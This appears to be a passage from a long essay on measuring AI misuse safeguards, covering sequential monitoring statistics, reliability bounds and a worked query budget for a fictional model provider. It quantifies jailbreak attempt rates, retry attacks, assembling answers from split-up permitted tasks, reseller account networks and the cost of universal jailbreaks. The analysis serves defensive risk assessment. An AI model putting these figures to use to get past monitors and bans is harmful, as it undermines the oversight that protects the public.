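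Wrongly reporting a user to the police does much more damage than giving them a weaker answer, so people have to decide whether to report. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that conversations in which users plan to harm others go to a small trained team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group with millions of messages to search could not keep up. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many conversations the cases came from (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report in early 2027.

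One case shows that detection may not be enough. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it, but did not tell the police. Eight months later the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean legal commentary, reports OpenAI's position that the conversations justified a ban but fell short of the company's higher internal standard for contacting police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. In both accounts, monitoring had detected the activity. A lower standard for reporting might have helped here, but it would also send more innocent people's conversations to the police.

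### Checking the same figure again and again

Providers also watch their safety statistics for signs that a safeguard is getting worse. Checking these statistics many times can mislead them, even if the monitor makes no mistakes.

Suppose a provider tests each week whether the failure rate has changed, using a standard test with a 5% chance of finding a change when there is none. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's data separately, lowers the chance to about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and 32% after 50, but it still approaches 100% if the checks never stop. A developer who keeps testing until the results look good and then stops can make the opposite error, concluding that a system is safer than it is.

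Anytime-valid tests solve this with a guarantee that covers every check at once. Most of them use an e-process, which *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "the failure rate is at most 0.1%". If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's average wealth is at most $1 whenever they choose to stop.

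Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. Since their average wealth can't exceed $1, the chance of ever getting there is at most one in 20. Ville's inequality is the general result that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A provider can therefore check after every request and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

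For example, a provider might bet that a failure rate supposed to be at most 0.1% has tripled to 0.3%. Each failure then triples the wealth (0.003/0.001), and each success reduces it by about 0.2% (0.997/0.999). If the true rate is 0.1%, the gains and losses balance on average. Five failures in 1,000 attempts bring the wealth to about $33, enough for an alarm, but four bring it to only $11.

| Attempts | Failures expected at 0.1% | Needed for an alarm, one planned test | Needed for an alarm, checking every time |
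|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 21 |

Being able to check at any time means that a few more failures occur before the alarm. If the failure rate has tripled, the alarm comes after an average of 2,300 to 3,200 attempts.

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose each question based on earlier answers and stop at any point. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate a model on the most informative questions, so fewer answers need grading. Both methods need fresh evidence for each bet, so neither makes it safe to keep reusing one set of test questions.

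E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, monitors a model's work on a single task. After each step, a second model scores the work so far, and the e-process compares how likely those scores are in failed and successful attempts. In theory, a 1% limit means that at most 1% of successful attempts ever trigger an alarm, however many steps they take. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee is weaker in practice because it depends on the sample of past attempts used for calibration.

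Even the exact guarantee would cover only one attempt at a time. On a service with 100 million successful attempts a day, a 1% limit still allows a million false alarms a day. E-processes account for repeated looks at the same evidence, but a provider that runs millions of them still has the same problem with rare events.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the safeguard has got worse or users have started asking harder questions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the related point that harmless changes in the data should not trigger a costly response, and says that nobody has yet applied anytime-valid methods to the evidence used in AI governance.

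### What a clean record proves

When a monitor or test finds no failures in n attempts, one can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. The 1,100 failed attacks on Fable 5.1's browser safeguards therefore gave an upper limit of 0.27%.

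A clean record is weak evidence of safety over a much longer period of use. A million requests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of three in a million, which would produce 3,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what to expect next. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without failures, is

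t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, an observer would first have to see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

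In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. If the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

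A developer can run many copies of a language model at once, which seems to avoid this difficulty. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean requests, or three days of traffic in the example. But the requests have to resemble real use, and somebody has to know that the answers were clean. A judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag three million of them, and reviewers would have to clear every one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and made a similar point about ordinary software. Faster computers had made very long tests possible, so doubts about whether the test could recognize a failure now mattered more. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

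### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know how a team built a system and how similar systems have performed, and Bayesian methods let them combine this knowledge with test results. The danger is that the conclusion may depend mostly on what they believed before testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that the system will run a million hours without failure has to believe in roughly those odds from the start.

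Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as the probability that the failure rate lies within a certain range, and then uses the worst prediction consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this with a standard analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The goal in the comparison is to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks.

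| Failures seen | Tasks needed, standard analysis | Tasks needed, conservative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 to 86,230 |

The range depends on the beliefs the assessor states. With some sets of beliefs, no amount of later success is enough after a single failure.

The method predicts a higher chance of future success when the assessor has reason to think the program may contain no faults. A long record without failures can then bring that prediction close to 100%. This might apply to a short program that shuts down a reactor. The case is much weaker for a language model that samples its answers, because nobody has shown that its chance of failure is zero on any broad range of requests. Salako and Muhammad also warn that the results assume independent tasks, and that earlier work found that small departures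 from independence matter a great deal.

A more practical use of these methods is to expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at one stage supports a cautious prediction for the next. Small steps help because, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator who extends a clean record by 1% has a 99% chance of no failure in the extension, while one who adds ten times the record's length has only a 9% chance. A chatbot company could release a model to a small group first, though attackers may wait for the full release.

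### What only volume can show

Heavy use also reveals failures that tests would probably miss. If one request in ten million causes a particular failure, a test of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of including it. A service with a billion requests a day will produce about 100 cases a day and 3,000 in a month, and a month's cases are enough to measure the rate to within about 4%. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers know some products are extremely reliable because so many copies have been in use.

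OpenAI uses AI judges to look for misbehavior by its models across millions of conversations. The judges quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user. They found some problems that users had complained about and others that users seemed not to have noticed.

However, a company finds only the problems it looks for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at first missed how many disturbing conversations its users were having, even though it had the data. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

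A high volume of requests helps much more in measuring false alarms than in measuring misses. In the opening example, reviewers who read a few thousand alarms would learn the false-alarm rate almost exactly, since nearly every alarm is false. The one missed request is among 999 million others that the monitor passed. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of those every day would expect to find a miss about once in 270 years.

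The provider can instead send its own harmful requests and count how many the monitor catches. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 requests, all caught, to claim a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence. It would have to repeat the test whenever the threshold changed, using new requests that reflect current attacks.

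## Working out a query budget

A query budget is the number of attempts attackers can make before a guarantee stops holding at its stated level. The example below calculates one for a fictional company that sells access to a language model with filters against questions about weapons. Some inputs come from published tests, and the rest are assumptions that a real company would replace with its own figures.

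### Choosing a tolerance

The company first has to decide what counts as a serious failure and how often it can accept one. Suppose a failure means an outsider gets usable answers to most of a set of dangerous questions, and the company accepts a 10% chance of this each year.

The 10% is an assumption because there is no published figure to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no AI provider that expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability. Older industries do publish such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards but don't specify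 a probability of harm.

The 10% chance is far above those limits, but it is the chance of a failure, and the limits are for deaths. If one failure in 1,000 led to a death (also an assumption), the yearly chance of a death would be one in 10,000, about the most the British regulators would tolerate.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the period a probability covers matters as much as the percentage. With a billion conversations a year, a 10% yearly chance works out to about one in ten billion per conversation.

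### Dividing it among routes

The company can split its 10% among the four ways a failure might happen. By the union bound (derived under "What repeated queries do to a safety guarantee"), the total risk stays within 10% even if those failures are related. All four shares are assumptions.

| Route to a failure | Share of the yearly tolerance |
|---|---|
| An attacker finds a reusable technique | 5% |
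| An attacker retries each question until it works | 2% |
| An attacker assembles the answers from permitted ones | 2% |
| The safety test makes a model look safer than it is | 1% |

For the first route, Cunningham and colleagues report that one high-risk technique got past their production filters in about 198,000 attempts. Dividing 5% by that rate gives a budget of 9,900 attempts a year. But the true rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a single find, and it could be as high as one in 42,000 at 95% confidence. An assessor could use the lower end of the range to avoid needless restrictions, but the more cautious upper end suits a safety limit better. It allows about 2,100 attempts a year.

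| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tolerance | 5% a year | assumed |
| Chance of a find per attempt | up to 1 in 42,000 | sourced: upper limit from Cunningham and colleagues' count |
| Attempts allowed to all attackers together | 2,100 a year | calculated |
| Accounts that attackers use | 100 a year | assumed |
| Attempts allowed per account | 21 | calculated |
| Chance of a ban per attempt | 4.8% | calculated |

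The last step follows because an account lasts 1/d attempts on average if each attempt has a chance d of leading to a ban. The company would have to run its own test attempts to check that its monitor achieves 4.8%, since providers don't publish this figure.

On the second route, the attacker has no special technique and varies each question until it works. Suppose the attacker needs answers to 20 questions. If a share u of such questions is still unanswered after N attempts at each, the chance of getting all 20 answers is (1 − u)^20. To keep that chance to 2%, u must stay at 18% or more. Biroli's fitted curve for a small open model falls to 18% after about 340 attempts per question, or roughly 6,700 in total.

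That is more than three times the limit for the first route. The company can't tell which route an attempt belongs to, so it has to apply the lower limit to both. With 2,100 attempts, the chance of getting all 20 answers by persistence is about 0.01%, so the company could move nearly all of this 2% to the first route. That would raise the overall limit to about 2,900 attempts.

The third route can't be budgeted this way. In the example under "The case for rationing the attacker", each query carried a 2% chance of a ban, and someone who needed 12 permitted answers got them all about 80% of the time. Cutting that 80% to 2% would take a 28% chance of a ban for each innocent-looking question, and few honest customers would keep their accounts for a week. The company has to protect this route by other means, such as identity checks for sensitive subjects, or admit that its 10% doesn't include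 this route.

### When the assumptions change

First, the exponent might change (see "The case for treating risk as a failure rate times attempts"). Feng and colleagues hold it fixed, but it rises in Biroli's curve. Both columns below start from Biroli's fitted value at 100 attempts and show how many attempts per question the attacker needs.

| Chance of getting all 20 answers | Exponent fixed at 0.5 | Rising exponent |
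|---|---|---|
| 2% | 430 | 340 |
| 50% | 11,700 | 2,050 |

A company that accepted a 50% risk and assumed a fixed exponent would allow almost six times too many attempts if the rising curve were right. At a 2% risk, the error is about a quarter, because 340 attempts is not far beyond the 100 that a tester would have measured. Tight budgets therefore depend less on the choice of curve, and here the drift doesn't change the final limit, because the first route sets that limit.

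The number of accounts matters far more:

| Attackers' accounts a year | Attempts allowed per account | Chance of a ban needed per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | impossible |

The last row uses the size of the largest reseller network that Anthropic described. If every account lost access after its first attempt, 20,000 accounts would still make 20,000 attempts, and the upper limit on this route would be 48% instead of 5%.

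Linking accounts helps more than a stricter monitor. If the 1,000 accounts belong to ten groups of 100, and each ban has a 10% chance of exposing the rest of the group, each group uses about ten accounts before the company finds the others. The ten groups together then use about 100 accounts, so a 4.8% chance of a ban is enough again.

The budget stops working once a universal jailbreak appears. If the technique works on 90% of attempts, a 5% share covers about one-twentieth of an attempt. The failure the share was meant to prevent has already happened, and the company now needs to know how long it has before somebody uses the technique to cause harm.

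### Budgeting the attacker's time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) bases its whole calculation on time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer pays a red team to get past its safeguards and work through a set of harmful requests, and records how many each member fulfils and how long that takes. When the system would have banned a member, it notifies them and adds time to their score instead of closing their account. A second team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account.

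The developer then estimates how many people give up. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant, Q the number of requests they make per day, and E(r) the time that safeguards add to r requests. With safeguards, the chance of success p_post satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress but takes longer. The developer averages the chance of success over the time people are willing to spend, then multiplies it by the yearly number of attempts and the damage from a success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the assistant gives the extra risk, or uplift.

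Suppose a project needs 100 answers at five a day, and the time people will spend is exponentially distributed with an average of 30 days.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 51% |
| Filters add 30 days | 50 | 19% |
| Bans add another 20 days | 70 | 10% |
| A universal jailbreak removes both delays | 20 | 51% |

Developers can also use the model to estimate how much time they have for repairs. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the yearly risk crossed the acceptable threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so their rule of fixing or restricting the AI model within one month left enough time. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

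Some of the assumptions are optimistic. The simulation holds the number of attempts steady after the jailbreak appears, though a published method would probably attract more people. Bans also help only for as long as they delay an attacker. If a reseller replaces a banned account within minutes, the third row of the table is hardly better than the second.

Even so, this approach handles the worst case better than counting attempts does, because it still gives the company a deadline after the safeguards have failed.

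### How many models a test can score

The remaining 1% covers a misleading safety test. Suppose the company holds 12,000 hidden prompts, the size of MLCommons's official refusal set, and wants every score to be within two percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence. If it lists k candidate models in advance, it needs

ln(2k/0.01) / (2 × 0.02²)

prompts, which is the log k rule from "The case that reusing a test seldom spoils it". By that rule, 12,000 prompts are enough for 73 candidates.

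If developers see each score before building the next model, the necessary size can grow with √k instead. The proofs don't give a realistic starting point for that growth, so the right-hand column assumes both rules require 6,600 prompts for one candidate. That assumption is probably optimistic.

| Hidden prompts | Candidates, log k rule | Candidates, √k rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 12,000 | 73 | 3 |
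| 24,000 | 1.1 million | 13 |

The company can choose which column applies by controlling what developers learn. Suppose the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail" and retires the prompts once a candidate passes. Developers can then reach a 50th candidate only if the first 49 all fail, so the guarantee has to cover only that one sequence of results. The log k rule therefore holds even though developers adapt after every failure. If they instead receive a score for each category of harm, they should plan for new prompts after about three candidates.

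A margin of error of two percentage points is also wide for a model that answers only 1% of harmful requests. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

### What renews a budget

Software engineers use a similar idea, the error budget, to decide when they can take risks with a service. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for a service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. Once the service exceeds that number, the team stops all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until it is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a formal review.

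Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why such a rule is useful. Developers want to release quickly and reliability engineers want fewer changes, so they agree on a number in advance and use a monitoring system that neither side controls to keep count. An AI company could likewise decide before launch what would make it restrict a model, and have someone outside the product team keep the count.

Renewing the budget by the calendar, as Thurgood's policy does for outages, doesn't work for queries. The policy can drop a five-week-old outage from the count because it does no further damage, but a jailbreak that someone found five weeks ago still works unless the company has fixed it.

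| Event | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|
| New test prompts that no developer has used | Renews the test's budget in full |
| A fixed flaw | Cancels what attackers learned about that flaw, but the company has to measure the failure rate again |
| A new model or filter | Nothing until the company has measured its failure rate |
| A new account for a banned attacker | Nothing, since the attempts count towards the same total |
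| A new day or month | Nothing |

The 10% allowance renews each year only because the company defined its tolerance annually. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure would be 65% if the years were independent.

Error budgets also treat failures as interchangeable, which Google admits they are not. It contrasts profile pictures failing to load with a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, which would justify taking down the whole service. The failures budgeted for here are of the second kind, so an unused allowance for them is no reason to take more risks elsewhere.

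### Queries, money or hours

A company can count and limit queries, but the same number of queries can take very different amounts of effort. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made about 114 attempts an hour, so 2,100 attempts would take them about 18 hours, while a program could make as many in minutes.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures effort by computation instead. It adds up the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, including any that the attacker runs on other models, and reports the total at which half of the harmful requests have succeeded. Against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an attack that reuses fixed templates needed 23 trillion operations, one in which another model rewrites the request needed 39 trillion, and one that requires access to the model's internals needed 400 trillion. Within ten steps, these attacks succeeded on 94%, 97% and 73% of requests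 respectively. The attack that needed the most computation was also the least effective, and a query count would have hidden the difference in computation.

The effort needed to elicit harmful output from the same model also varied up to fivefold between categories of harm. A company that budgets from the average would underprotect the category that takes the least effort. The study allowed at most ten queries per request, used small models and set its threshold at 50%, so a company can't use its figures to set a budget for a 5% risk.

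Money is easier for outsiders to interpret. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain how FAR.AI calculated the cost of jailbreaks. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model and counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal combinations for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. An experienced tester then chose 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

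The tester's success rate was about 12 times the random rate for Grok and 26 times for Gemini, so the price of a jailbreak depends heavily on who is looking for it. The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has the team's tools, and they leave out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not as absolute prices.

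Expert hours account for skill, which queries and money don't, but they lose their meaning once attackers automate the search. Enforcing limits in queries is probably most practical, because a company can't see how much money or time an attacker spends. Money and hours are more useful for setting the budget's assumptions, such as how many accounts a criminal group could afford and how many people would keep going for a month.

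### Whether a budget gives false confidence

Critics of such calculations worry that a precise-looking number will be used to justify a release that nobody would otherwise have defended. This could easily happen, as in an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), where an organization considers a new system acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. The paper also warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to the choice of measure and to assumptions such as independence. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) objects more generally that quantitative risk assessment relies on subjective targets and expert judgment.

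The worked budget is open to both criticisms. Its limit of 2,100 attempts is based on a single find. The yearly risk from 2,100 attempts has a 95% range of 0.03% to 6%, before allowing for attackers who differ from the testers. The number of accounts is a guess, and a larger guess would make the plan impossible. A manager who wanted to release the model could adjust either input until the total came to 10%.

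Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right, because a company without a budget still allows some number of attempts but doesn't know what risk it has accepted. Writing down the inputs also lets other people challenge them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in their main claim, or at least which parts of the argument are weakest. For a query budget, the first weak point the developer should name is the number of accounts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

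The objection is much stronger against using a budget to approve a release than against using it to stop one. The budget showed that query limits can't protect against split-up tasks or a network of 20,000 accounts, and no plausible change to the inputs would reverse either result. But the conclusion that 100 accounts and a 4.8% chance of a ban are safe enough could change with the next discovery. A company could reasonably let a failed budget block a release, but require independent evidence before approving a release that passes.
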